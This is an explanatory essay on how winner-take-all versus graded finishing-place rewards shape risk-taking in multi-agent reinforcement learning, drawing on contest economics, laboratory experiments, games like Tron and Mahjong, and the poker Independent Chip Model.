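# Winner-take-all and graded rewards in free-for-all multi-agent training

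## Free-for-all contests and the reward for each finishing place

A free-for-all is a contest among three or more agents with no fixed teams, in which each agent is rewarded for its own result. Examples include four-player Mahjong and video games that the last survivor wins. Machine learning researchers use such games to train and test agents, and must choose the reward for each finishing place. Some reward only the winner, while others also reward lower places. Agents learn from these rewards, so the choice can affect how much risk an agent takes, how hard it competes, which rivals it attacks and how quickly it improves.

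Much of the best-known work on game-playing agents, such as the work on chess and Go, concerns two-sided games, where the choice of reward for each finishing place does not matter. Recent work often studies two-sided games too. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that beat the strongest human players of an online strategy game in one-on-one matches. Their simulator also runs the game's free-for-all mode, but they leave learning in that mode to future work.

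### Training four agents against each other

This section uses the example of Tron, a grid game in *Colosseum RL* (2019), a set of test environments for more than two players by Shmakov, Lanier and colleagues. Four agents start around a 15-by-15 arena. On every turn, each agent moves forward, left or right and leaves a wall behind it. An agent that runs into any wall, including its own, is out. The order of the crashes determines the ranking, and the last agent still moving finishes first. In the original game, an agent receives 1 point for every move it survives, −1 for crashing and 10 for finishing first without a tie. The argument below uses a modified version in which each agent receives a single reward at the end of the game, based only on its finishing place.

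Each agent acts on a policy, here a neural network that takes in the board and gives a probability for each of the three moves. An untrained network moves more or less at random. A policy gradient improves it from experience: the agent plays a game, and the learning rule makes the moves it played more or less likely according to the reward that followed. After a move *a* in situation *h*, the network's parameters θ change in proportion to

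A · ∇θ log πθ(a | h)

where πθ(a | h) is the probability the policy gave to that move and ∇θ log πθ(a | h) is the direction of change that raises it. A, the advantage, is the reward that followed minus the reward the agent could have expected at that point. A positive advantage makes the move more likely next time, a negative one less likely. Shmakov and colleagues, like Straka and colleagues, use a variant called Proximal Policy Optimization, which caps how far a single update can shift the policy.

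In self-play, the opponents are current or earlier copies of the agent. In the simplest form, the current policy plays every seat. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained agents for a four-player card game this way, with the decisions from all four seats feeding the same network. Shmakov and colleagues instead froze the opponents and replaced them with the newest copy whenever the learner's win rate passed a threshold of 50% or 80%. In some runs they also kept a pool of up to 16 past versions.

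It is unclear which training opponents produce the strongest agents. Patwa's agent won 43.5% of games against three copies of a scripted player after training against its current self, and 40.6% after training against older checkpoints. Chance would be 25%, and each figure comes from a single training run. Shmakov and colleagues report a preliminary result in Tron, where agents trained only against a simple scripted opponent did better than self-play agents in a tournament of 25,000 games.

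### Three schedules and their order

A reward schedule is the list R1, R2, ..., Rn of what first, second, ..., last place receives. The payments never rise from one place to the next, and first place receives more than last; if every place paid the same, nothing an agent did would matter to it. Winner-take-all pays first place and gives every other place the same lower amount, usually zero. A graded schedule also pays or distinguishes places below the first. Two graded schedules will recur: the linear schedule, which has equal steps between places, and the all-but-last schedule, which pays everyone equally except the agent in last place. With four agents and a total of 1 to hand out, they look like this:

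| Schedule | First | Second | Third | Last | Sum for the top 1, 2 and 3 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Linear | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2, 5/6, 1 |
| All-but-last | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3, 2/3, 1 |

We can use the final column to compare the schedules. When two schedules have the same total, one is more unequal if its top *k* places together receive at least as much as the other's for every *k*. Economists call this the Lorenz order and use it to compare income distributions. Winner-take-all is more unequal than linear, and linear is more unequal than all-but-last. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, point out that winner-take-all and all-but-last are the two extremes among all schedules that give last place nothing. Some schedules in between cannot be ranked against each other. For example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2,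 0) gives first place more than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) does, but it gives the top two places less in total (0.8 against 1), so neither is more unequal.

The linear schedule gives a fixed reward, here 1/6, for each rival beaten. The round-robin version of *ArenaRL* (2026), a training method for agents on open-ended tasks, scores each attempt at a task by the share of the other attempts it beats. Four clearly ranked attempts would score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which is double the linear schedule. However, the attempts all come from one policy rather than from separate contestants.

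Graded rewards for finishing place are also older than machine learning. *Suphx* (2020), a paper on a Mahjong-playing program, describes Japanese Mahjong rules in which four players begin with 25,000 points each and win or lose points over several rounds. At the end, each player receives ranking points based on their level and the rank of their accumulated score, however large or small the gaps between scores.

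### Which differences between schedules matter

Suppose a plan of play puts an agent in first place with probability p1, in second with p2, and so on. Its expected reward is

V = p1·R1 + p2·R2 + ... + pn·Rn

Now multiply every payment by a positive number *m* and add a constant *c* to each. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the plan's value becomes m·V + c. The same happens to every other plan, so whichever plan was best before is still best. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, treats the general case. Changes of this kind leave every player's best responses as they were, and hence the equilibria too, an equilibrium being a set of strategies from which no single agent can gain by changing its own. Tewolde also proves a converse: among changes that act on each player's payoff outcome by outcome, no other kind preserves the equilibria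 of every game. (The full class is slightly wider, since the added constant may depend on what the opponents do.)

With two players, subtracting R2 from both rewards and dividing by R1 − R2 turns any schedule into (1, 0), so each player maximises its chance of winning. Straka and colleagues use +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but 1 and 0, or 10 and 7, would lead to the same best strategy.

With three players, the same two steps reduce the rewards to (1, *s*, 0), where *s* can be anything from 0 to 1. Winner-take-all has *s* = 0, linear has *s* = 1/2, and all-but-last has *s* = 1. No rescaling turns one of these into another, so the designer has to choose *s*. With four players, there are two such numbers to choose, and with *n* players, as Nutz and Zhang note, there are *n* − 2.

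These equivalences hold for a single game that gives its reward once, at the end, but they can fail in training, where many learning rules discount later rewards. Patwa's rule, for example, multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. The schedules (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1, −1) differ only by a constant, but under discounting the first gives an agent a reason to win early, while the second gives it a reason to delay losing.

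### A safe second place against a gamble

Midway through a game of Tron, with all four agents still moving, one agent has two plans. It can seal itself into a pocket of the arena and always finish second, or it can cut across the leader's path and finish first with probability 0.4 or last with probability 0.6. The last column below shows a third plan, in which the agent seals itself into a smaller pocket and always finishes third.

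| Schedule | Always second | First with 0.4, last with 0.6 | Always third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| All-but-last | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Under winner-take-all, the gamble is worth 0.40 and the safe second place is worth nothing. Under the other two schedules the safe plan is better, even though only the rewards have changed. If the safe option is instead the smaller pocket, which guarantees third place, the gamble is still better under the linear schedule but worse under all-but-last.

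In general, if the alternative to winning is coming last, an agent should give up a certain second place when its chance of winning exceeds (R2 − R4)/(R1 − R4). This threshold is 0 under winner-take-all, 2/3 under linear and 1 under all-but-last rewards. Adding a constant to all the rewards or rescaling them doesn't change it.

The same arithmetic applies to the learning rule. Four equally strong agents can each expect a reward of 1/4 under any of the three schedules. Under winner-take-all, an agent that finishes second therefore has an advantage of −1/4 over the whole game, the same as if it had finished last, and the update makes the moves that led there less likely. Under the linear and all-but-last schedules, its advantage is +1/12, and the update makes those moves more likely. This example holds the rivals' behaviour fixed. If they respond to the same rewards, the 0.4 will change, and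 finding where the adjustments stop requires an equilibrium analysis.

### Rewards by rank and rewards by score

A free-for-all game with a fixed reward for each finishing place is constant-sum. One agent collects R1, another R2, and so on down to Rn, so the total is the same however the game ends, and what one agent gains, the others lose. A graded schedule moves reward between places but gives the four agents no common interest in any particular ending, so paying more of the places need not make the group as a whole less hostile. Two agents can still profit together at the expense of the other two. They can also do this under winner-take-all if they count their expected rewards together.

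If two agents tie for first, the total reward stays constant only if they split the rewards for first and second place, either evenly or by lot, as in the model of Nutz and Zhang. In the Tron tournament, Shmakov and colleagues gave tied agents the lower of the places at stake, so a tie for first would leave nobody with the first-place reward. Ties are frequent in Pommerman, a four-player game of laying bombs that Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues introduced in *Pommerman* (2018). When four copies of its standard scripted agent play each other, each wins only about 20% of the games, because so many end in draws. In *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*, Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020) give a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss in this game. The total is then −2 if one agent wins and 0 if all four draw. Four evenly matched agents would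 each expect −1/2 from a game with a winner, so they would all do better to stall for a draw. The total may also depend on which player finishes where if players at one table have different reward schedules, as in Mahjong, where ranking points depend on a player's level as well as on rank.

Song, Wojcicki and colleagues (2019), in *Arena*, a platform of 35 multi-agent games, sort rewards by exactly this kind of dependence. They distinguish five classes:

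- non-learnable, where no agent can affect its own reward;
- isolated, where an agent's reward does not depend on what the others do, such as a bonus for walking steadily;
- competitive, where no agent can change the sum of everyone's rewards;
- collaborative, where no agent's gain is another's loss and at least two agents gain together;
- mixed, which takes in everything else.

Their examples of the competitive class include rewarding agents by order of elimination, which is a reward schedule as the term is used here. Another example is rewarding agents by their share of a limited resource, provided they always exhaust it. This reward is constant-sum but doesn't depend only on rank, since each extra unit raises an agent's reward even if its place stays the same.

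Other score-based rewards need more checking because their total across players is not always constant. In Patwa's card game, the winner receives one point for every card left in the losers' hands, and each loser loses one point per card. The rewards always sum to zero, but a player who cannot win still has a reason to get rid of cards, which it would not have under pure winner-take-all. Blokus, a board game in *Colosseum RL*, rewards each player for the area it covers. The total is not constant because players can all cover more if they avoid blocking each other. The competitive level of *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark that runs multimodal models as agents in shooter games, gives each agent 0.75 times the fraction of opponents it defeats plus 0.25 times the fraction of the episode it survives. For a given number of defeats in an episode of fixed length, the total is higher when the defeats happen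 later. Rewards based on share of the board in Diplomacy, a game of negotiation, are also score-based.

### What the theory assumes about the contestants

The theory of prizes by rank comes from the economics of contests, where the contestants are typically fund managers competing for bonuses or employees competing for promotion. Economists usually model what each contestant can do, find the equilibrium for a given prize schedule, and then compare schedules. Nutz and Zhang do this for contestants who choose how long to keep gambling. They prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium for every schedule, with riskier play under more unequal schedules. Economists must also account for how much a contestant values an extra dollar, which Nutz and Zhang do by replacing each prize with its utility. This step is unnecessary when training an agent, because the prizes are already the rewards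 that the agent's learning rule maximises.

Even where the equilibrium is known, it gives less guidance with three or more players than with two. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is optimal and guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. Shmakov and colleagues give a counterexample from three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker. In one of its equilibria, the first two players lose on average to the third. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but both could gain by changing together. If a game has several equilibria, agents playing strategies from different equilibria may not be in equilibrium with each other.

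A policy gradient also may not reach an equilibrium. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, 2019) constructs games with any number of players in which the method avoids the equilibrium even when it starts nearby. In simulations, the players' strategies cycled, and the average over a cycle was not an equilibrium either. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an equilibrium meets an extra stability condition, a policy gradient that starts near it converges to it with high probability, and in a finite number of steps if the equilibrium strategies involve no randomness. Both results describe what happens close to an equilibrium, and four networks that begin a game of Tron with random moves may be far from one.

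## How paying only the winner makes agents gamble

In the Tron example, one agent chose between a few fixed plans while its rivals' behaviour stayed the same. Economists have solved a more general problem, in which contestants choose from a much wider range of gambles and all adjust to each other. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets each of *n* contestants choose any probability distribution for its performance, as long as the average is x0 and no performance is below zero. A contestant could perform at exactly x0 every time, toss a coin between 0 and 2·x0, or take a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 10·x0. Each contestant then makes one independent draw from its distribution. The highest draw earns R1, the next R2, and so on. Because contestants can't change their average performance, the reward schedule can only affect how they take risks.

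Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, study a version that unfolds over time. Each contestant starts with a total of x0 and watches it move up and down at random, as if from a rapid series of tiny bets. The total follows a Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. A contestant can stop at any time, must stop if its total reaches zero, and never sees the other totals. The highest final total wins the only prize. Nutz and Zhang extend this to every reward schedule.

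If the bets are fair, the two versions are the same game. Fair bets leave the average final total at x0 however a contestant decides when to stop, and a theorem by Skorokhod implies that a contestant can produce any distribution of final totals with mean x0 and no negative values with the right stopping rule. With two players, for example, each can pick a number α at random between 0 and 1 before the start and stop when its total first reaches (1 − α)·x0 or (1 + α)·x0. The final total is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2·x0, which is the two-player equilibrium.

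### Deriving the equilibrium

Suppose four agents with x0 = 1 don't gamble, so all four perform at exactly 1. If one of them instead performed at 1.01 with probability 0.99 and at 0 otherwise, it would finish first 99% of the time rather than share a four-way tie. Its expected reward would rise from 0.25 to 0.99 under winner-take-all, and to 0.33 even under all-but-last. The same kind of gamble works against any performance level that rivals hit with positive probability, so every schedule leads to some gambling, and ties have probability zero in equilibrium.

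Now suppose that each rival performs at or below *x* with probability F(x). An agent that performs at *x* beats any one rival with probability y = F(x). To finish in place *k*, it must beat n − k rivals and lose to the other k − 1. Its expected reward is therefore

g(y) = Σ Rk · C(n − 1, k − 1) · y^(n−k) · (1 − y)^(k−1), summed over k = 1 to n,

where C(n − 1, k − 1) counts the ways to choose which rivals finish ahead. Under winner-take-all with four agents, this is y³, the probability of beating all three rivals.

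In equilibrium, the expected reward g(F(x)) must rise in a straight line as *x* increases, because any bend would give agents a reason to change their play. Suppose that the three rivals spread their performance evenly between 0 and 2, so that F(x) = x/2. Under winner-take-all, an agent performing at *x* then expects a reward of (x/2)³, which curves upwards. Performing at 1 every time earns 1/8, while a coin toss between 0 and 2 earns 1/2 on average, so agents move towards the extremes. Under all-but-last, the expected reward curves downwards. Performing at 1 earns 0.29 and the coin toss earns only 0.17, so agents move towards the middle. When the line is straight, an agent expects the same reward from a fixed performance as from any gamble with the same average, as long as the gamble stays within the range that rivals use.

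Two points fix the line. A performance of zero always finishes last and earns Rn, and performing at x0 must earn the average reward, since that is what each of *n* identical agents expects. If the last place pays nothing and the rewards sum to 1, then

g(F(x)) = x / (n·x0).

The line stops where it reaches R1, at a performance of n·x0·R1. Beyond that point, a higher performance earns nothing extra, so no gamble can gain by going there. To find the equilibrium distribution, let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, standing for F(x), and solve for *x*:

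x = n·x0·g(U).

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2023), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, credit this general solution to the economist Roger Myerson, who published it in 1993.

### Four agents under three schedules

With four agents and x0 = 1, the formula gives the following results. The average performance is 1 in every column.

| | Winner-take-all | Linear | All-but-last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 4U³ | 2U | (4/3)(1 − (1 − U)³) |
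| Highest possible | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| Variance | 1.29 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Skewness | 1.06 | 0 | −1.06 |
| Chance of performing below 0.1 | 29% | 5% | 3% |
| Expected best of four | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Expected worst of four | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Under winner-take-all, an agent's typical performance is half its average, and it comes close to total failure in almost a third of games. A few very high results make up for this. Under all-but-last, an agent usually does slightly better than its average and occasionally much worse. The linear schedule spreads performance evenly. Winner-take-all gives the highest expected best of four results, even though no agent is any better. This higher expected best matters to a designer who needs only one good result.

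These differences come entirely from how the agents respond to the rewards. In equilibrium under winner-take-all, an individual agent gains nothing by gambling. It would also win a quarter of its games by performing at 1 every time, because its three rivals so often do badly. But if all four agents played safe, each would have a reason to gamble.

### More unequal schedules in general

Nutz and Zhang prove that the pattern in the table holds for any number of contestants. If two schedules have the same total and give nothing for last place, but one is more unequal, the curves of their equilibrium distributions F cross exactly once. The more unequal schedule makes low performances more likely below the crossing point and high performances more likely above it. In the example, the curves for winner-take-all and linear cross at a performance of 1.41. The chance of performing below 0.5 is 50%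 under winner-take-all and 25% under linear, and the chance of exceeding 2 is 21% under winner-take-all and zero under linear.

The proof starts by moving a little reward from one finishing place to a lower one, which produces a single crossing. A series of such moves leads from any schedule to any less unequal one. A series of single crossings need not produce a single crossing between the first and last schedules, so the proof needs a separate argument to compare those two. When the bets are fair, both schedules give the same average performance, and the more unequal one gives higher variance. Fang and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the average of every convex function of performance is at least as high under the more unequal schedule.

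The condition on last place matters because changing the last-place reward can make a schedule less unequal and still lead to more risk. Fang and colleagues show this for a schedule that rewards first to last place with (4, 3, 2, 1), when the designer moves 0.75 from first place to last to get (3.25, 3, 2, 1.75). Behaviour depends on how much each place's reward exceeds the last-place reward. After the change, second place gets a larger share of this excess and third place a smaller one, and the variance given by the formula rises from 0.33 to 0.40. To compare two schedules, a designer should therefore first subtract each schedule's last-place reward from all its rewards, then rescale them so that the totals match.

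For the same reason, penalizing last place can reduce risk, while extending the penalty to more places increases it again. Rewards of (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) are equivalent to winner-take-all and give a variance of 1.29. Cutting the last reward to zero lowers the variance to 0.27. Cutting third place to zero as well raises it to 0.68, and cutting second place too returns it to 1.29.

Skewness rises when the steps in reward between places grow more steeply towards the top, which a more unequal schedule does not always do. In an example from Fang and colleagues, (3, 3, 0, 0) is more unequal than (3, 2, 1, 0) and produces a higher variance in performance (0.49 against 0.33), but performance is symmetric around the average under both schedules. With two equal prizes, agents cluster near the top and bottom of the range because their reward depends only on whether they finish in the upper half.

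Fang and colleagues prove that adding contestants without adding prizes always makes performance more dispersed. Under winner-take-all with x0 = 1, the variance is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 0.33 with two agents, 1.29 with four and 4.26 with ten. With ten agents, the median performance is only 0.02. If this carries over to training, rewarding only the winner should lead to far more gambling in a large free-for-all than in a small one.

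### A laboratory test with people

Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on students at Wuhan University. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers on the whole numbers from 0 to 50, where the average value could be at most 9, and the computer drew a performance from it. Groups played 20 rounds for prizes that depended on rank. The experiment used the three schedules from the table, each with prizes totaling 400 units and 10 units for last place. Under winner-take-all, the prizes were 370, 10, 10 and 10.

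| | Predicted standard deviation | Observed | Predicted skewness | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 10.2 | 9.2 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| Linear | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| All-but-last | 3.4 | 3.8 | −1.06 | −0.97 |

The standard deviations are in the predicted order, and two of the three do not differ significantly from the predicted values. Under winner-take-all, people gambled less than predicted and with much less skew. The theory was less accurate for smaller changes to the rewards. A schedule moderately steeper than linear, with prizes of 270, 90, 30 and 10, was predicted to raise the standard deviation from 5.2 to 7.5, but the observed figure was 5.9, not significantly above the linear group's. Contrary to another prediction, tripling both the number of players and the number of prizes did not make performance more dispersed.

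This is good evidence that the effect goes in the predicted direction in practice, at least when the schedules differ greatly. However, people in the task directly controlled their distributions, which is rarely possible in a game.

### When the odds are slightly unfavourable

The bets so far have broken even on average. Seel and Strack's main result is that contestants under winner-take-all still gamble when each bet loses a little on average, and that their losses can be large.

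Suppose four agents each start with 20 points and can make as many one-point bets as they like, each with a 47.5% chance of winning. If nobody bets, they all tie at 20 and each has a 25% chance of finishing first. But if only one agent bets, and it keeps betting until it reaches 21 or goes broke, it finishes first 89% of the time. The bets lose points on average, but that doesn't lower the agent's expected reward, because rewards depend only on rank.

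Nutz and Zhang's formula for the equilibrium becomes

x = (1/A) · ln(1 + n·B·g(U)), with A = −2μ/σ² and B = exp(A·x0) − 1,

where μ is the average change in the total per unit of time and σ² its variance. In this example A is about 0.1. The formula treats the bets as continuous, so the results are approximate. The average agent finishes with 14.5 points under winner-take-all, 18.3 under linear and 19.1 under all-but-last. Paying only the winner therefore costs the average agent more than a quarter of its points, while the all-but-last schedule costs it less than a twentieth. Nutz and Zhang prove the general result: with unfavourable odds, average performance always falls as the schedule becomes more unequal.

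Under winner-take-all, the average loss grows as the odds worsen, but only up to a point. The average agent loses about 1.9 points when each bet has a 49.75% chance of winning, compared with 5.5 at 47.5%. If the odds are bad enough, agents hardly bet at all and losses shrink again. Seel and Strack prove this pattern for two players.

*Gambling in risk-taking contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2024) tested this on 240 students in Maastricht. Students played in pairs. Each player watched their own number, which started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 four times a second, and whoever stopped at the higher number won.

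| Chance of moving up | Predicted average | Observed in the contest | Observed without a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.54 | 14.69 | 14.24 |
| 47% | 13.71 | 12.86 | 12.73 |
| 33.8% | 14.53 | 14.70 | 14.36 |

The largest loss came at the middle odds, as predicted, but it was larger than predicted. In the part of the experiment shown in the final column, players had no opponent, and their chance of a prize was proportional to the number at which they stopped. They should have stopped immediately, but they gambled about as much as in the contest. Embrey and colleagues suggest that people gamble partly for the sake of gambling, so the experiment does not show that the contest alone caused the losses.

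When the odds favour the agents, a more unequal schedule still makes both very low and very high performances more likely, but it also raises the average, because agents bet for longer. It is then no longer riskier in the sense of Fang and colleagues, which compares distributions with equal averages. Nutz and Zhang show that an observer who mildly dislikes risk would prefer the results of the more unequal schedule, while one who strongly dislikes it would prefer those of the more equal one. If the odds are too good, the model has no equilibrium in which agents eventually stop betting. For four agents with 20 points under winner-take-all, this happens once the chance of winning each bet exceeds about 50.4%.

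### What carries over to trained agents

A trained agent influences its distribution of results only through its moves, which combine with the rivals' moves and any chance events in the game. Training can therefore select only among the distributions that some policy can produce. In Tron, an agent might have a handful of plans with different risks, and the riskier ones may well have a lower average result. The example with unfavourable bets is probably a better guide to such games than the one with fair bets.

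Having fewer options can also change how agents respond to a schedule. Fang and colleagues describe an earlier model by Gaba and others, in which contestants compete for several identical prizes and can choose only symmetric distributions. These contestants take as much risk as possible if fewer than half of them win a prize, and none if more than half do. With four agents, winner-take-all still leads to more risk than all-but-last, but a designer who slightly changes the number of prizes may see no effect on behaviour, or a very large one.

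It is also unclear whether training would find the equilibrium. Suppose that, under winner-take-all, all three of an agent's rivals score 0 or 2 with equal probability. The agent can beat them by aiming slightly higher, at 2.01, and accepting a slightly larger chance of 0. If the rivals do the same, the target keeps rising. Once they score 4 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, all three score zero in 42% of games, so an agent that always scores 1 wins 42% of the time. Safe play is then worthwhile again, and the cycle can restart. This assumes that agents respond fully to their rivals' latest behaviour, whereas a policy gradient takes small steps. But an agent at the equilibrium has little incentive to stay there, since so many other gambles earn exactly the same. The convergence result of Giannou and colleagues requires a stability condition that an equilibrium of this kind may not meet.

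Three further assumptions often fail in real games:

- **Equal skill.** Seel and Strack also solve a two-player contest with unequal starting totals. With fair bets and totals of 1 and 0.5, the weaker player first bets until it reaches either 1 or zero, each with probability 1/2. If it reaches 1, it then plays like the stronger player. However, *Skewing the odds*, a study of contests for identical prizes, finds that weak contestants do not always choose high-risk strategies when each contestant's ability is private. A mixed pool of old and new policies might therefore show different levels of risk-taking from four equal copies, and not always more from the weakest.

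- **Independent luck.** A gamble only helps an agent overtake its rivals if their results don't move with its own. If four agents with equal totals all bet everything on the same coin toss, they all double their totals or all lose them, and the ranking stays the same. In a game where one chance event affects everyone, agents trained on winner-take-all rewards should favour risks that set them apart from the others, which is not the same as favouring a high variance.

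- **No interaction.** In the model, an agent's choices affect its rivals' places but never their performance. A Tron agent that cuts across the leader's path may crash, but it may also make the leader crash. The attack can be worthwhile even if it does nothing for the agent's own survival, and the model has no way to represent this.

In the model, contestants also cannot see how their rivals are doing. Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016), in *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, found in a laboratory experiment that the link between relative rewards and risk depends critically on whether people have information about their peers' strategies and results. Agents in most games can see at least some of this information, and an agent that sees it is behind has different reasons to gamble from one that is ahead.

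## How the current standing changes the value of a risk

An agent that can see the standings can judge a risk by how it changes its chances of finishing in each place. The value of the current standing is the agent's expected reward from that point on, and a risk is worth taking when it raises this value on average. The value depends on the reward schedule and also on how the game ends, which affects the chances of finishing in each place. A poker tournament runs until one player has all the chips, but Japanese Mahjong stops after a limited number of rounds, so players who are behind have much more reason to gamble near the end of a Mahjong game.

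### Chips and prizes in a poker tournament

In a typical poker tournament, all players start with the same number of chips, and a player who loses them all is out. The last player left wins, the last one to go out comes second, and so on. Most tournaments pay several places.

Poker players usually value a position with the Independent Chip Model (ICM), which assumes that everyone is equally skilled. It works like a lottery in which every chip is a ticket. The owner of the first ticket drawn finishes first. That player's other tickets are then removed, the next ticket drawn decides second place, and so on. If players 1 and 2 hold shares x1 and x2 of the chips, player 1 finishes first with probability x1, and player 1 finishes first with player 2 second with probability x1 · x2/(1 − x1).

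Gilbert (2009), in *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion*, derives the rule for first place by assuming that a player's bets break even on average. The player's average number of chips therefore stays constant, and the player finishes with either all the chips or none. A player with 20% of the chips must therefore win the tournament 20% of the time, however boldly it bets. Gilbert notes that the rule for lower places did not come from any model of how chips move between players.

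Under winner-take-all, a player's value is proportional to its chips. The player should accept any bet that gains chips on average and refuse any that loses them, whether it is ahead or behind.

Graded prizes change this. Suppose that three players each have a third of the chips, and two of them consider betting everything against each other. The loser finishes third. The winner goes on with two-thirds of the chips against the bystander's one-third. With a total of 100 in prizes, ICM gives these values:

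| Prizes | Each player before the bet | After winning | After losing | Break-even chance of winning | Bystander after the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0/0 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0 | 50% | 33.3 |
| 50/30/20 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 20 | 57% | 36.7 |
| 50/50/0 | 33.3 | 50 | 0 | 67% | 50 |

For three-player rewards in the reduced form (1, *s*, 0), the break-even chance of winning the bet is (1 + s)/(2 + s), which is 60% for the linear schedule (*s* = 0.5). In a coin-toss bet with prizes of 50/30/20, on average the two players who bet lose 1.7 each and the bystander gains 3.3.

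Gilbert proves that this pattern holds generally under ICM. A fair bet between two players lowers both players' expected prizes and raises everyone else's, as long as at least one remaining player will receive less than the second prize. The proof splits the prizes into parts. Prizes of 50/30/20, for example, amount to 20 for the winner, 10 for each of the top two, and 20 for each player. A player's expected winnings from the first part are proportional to their chips, and the last part is fixed, so neither gives a reason for caution. The only reason for caution is the 10 for the top two, because in a bet against one opponent, losing chips lowers a player's chance of a top-two finish by more than winning the same number raises it.

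The result can fail when three or more players are in the same bet. In Gilbert's example, four players have 140, 10, 10 and 50 chips, and the top three receive equal prizes. The leader makes a fair bet in which it either wins 8 chips from each of the 10-chip players or loses 8 to each. The bet raises each 10-chip player's chance of a prize from 52.6% to 53.2% and lowers the chance of the 50-chip player, who stayed out, by about 0.8 percentage points.

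### Leaders, middle players and short stacks

Players with different numbers of chips need different chances of winning to break even on a bet. Suppose the leader has 60% of the chips, the middle player 30% and the short player 10%. Two of them each bet as many chips as the smaller of their two stacks. The table shows the chance each needs under ICM.

| Player and opponent | 100/0/0 | 50/30/20 | 50/50/0 |
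|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against middle | 50% | 52% | 65% |
| Middle against leader | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Leader against short | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Short against leader | 50% | 56% | 60% |
| Middle against short | 50% | 51% | 52% |
| Short against middle | 50% | 52% | 53% |

The middle player has the most to lose in a bet against the leader. If it loses, it finishes third, even though the short player was much more likely to go out next. The leader would still have 30% of the chips after losing the same bet. With prizes of 50/30/20, if the leader bets everything, the middle player should therefore fold any hand that wins less than 65% of the time. Against the short player, the middle player can bet almost as freely as under winner-take-all.

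No player in this table should take a bet at worse than even odds. Being behind does not by itself justify a gamble here, because the short player can wait for a good bet or for the other two to bet against each other. This assumes that players lose no chips by waiting, whereas in real poker they must regularly make forced bets.

### Tests of the chip model

*Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* (Kim, 2025) compared ICM's predictions with the results of real tournaments, using 2,500 records of end-of-day chip counts covering 33,478 players. Kim scaled the remaining prizes in each tournament to sum to 1. The mean squared error was 0.0043 for ICM and 0.0068 for a simple rule that assumes players finish in order of their chip counts.

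In the 1,504 cases with ten players or fewer, ICM slightly underestimated the winnings of players with large stacks and overestimated those of players with small ones. Players in the top quarter by chip count each beat the prediction by an average of 0.56% of the remaining prize money, and those in the bottom quarter fell short by an average of 0.44%. Kim's significance tests treat players in the same tournament as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. An earlier study of 25 tournaments, which Kim summarises, also found that large stacks did better than predicted, but it found no shortfall for small ones.

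Part of the error may come from skill, since better players tend to build larger stacks, and part may come from the formula itself. *The Dependent Chip Model (DCM)* (Besalú, 2021) proposes an alternative in which all remaining players repeatedly bet everything they can, each with the same chance of winning. It usually gives more than ICM to the players with the largest stacks and less to those with the smallest, as Kim's correction does. When only first place pays, the two models give identical values, so the value of a position under winner-take-all depends less on the choice of model.

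### What chip counts leave out

In poker, two players make forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind, before the cards are dealt, and these bets rotate around the table. ICM uses only chip counts, so it gives two players with equal stacks the same value even if one is about to post the big blind and the other posts nothing.

*ICM Out! Better Tournament Strategy from Computed Continuations, vs. Solvers and LLMs* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured the cost of such omissions in a three-player tournament small enough to solve by computer. The players share 45 chips, the blinds are 1 and 2, and players can only bet everything ("jam") or fold. The prizes are $750,000, $250,000 and $0. Subtracting the last prize from each prize in a 50/30/20 split and rescaling gives the same payouts.

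Their solution method comes from earlier work by Ganzfried and Sandholm. It starts with a guess at the value of each of the 946 ways to divide the chips among the seats. For each division, it finds an approximate equilibrium for a single hand, using the guessed values as rewards for the hand's possible outcomes. These equilibria give new values, and the process repeats until the values settle. In the final solution, no player can gain more than $365 in expected prize money by changing its play in one hand. A full equilibrium would also have to rule out gains from changes across several hands. Other starting guesses led to noticeably different values for some positions, so the method does not determine a unique way to play.

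When all three players have 15 chips, the computed value is $341,568 for the player without a blind, $335,458 for the small blind and $322,973 for the big blind. ICM gives each player $333,333.

Li and Huang then solved every hand again with ICM's values in place of the computed ones and compared the two strategies. They changed one player's strategy at a time and kept its opponents' strategies fixed. The strategy based on computed values earned $214 more per hand on average, about 0.02% of the prize pool, and did better in 2,433 of the 2,838 combinations of stacks and seat. About 61% of the gain came from distinguishing the seats, and the rest came from more accurate values for the stacks.

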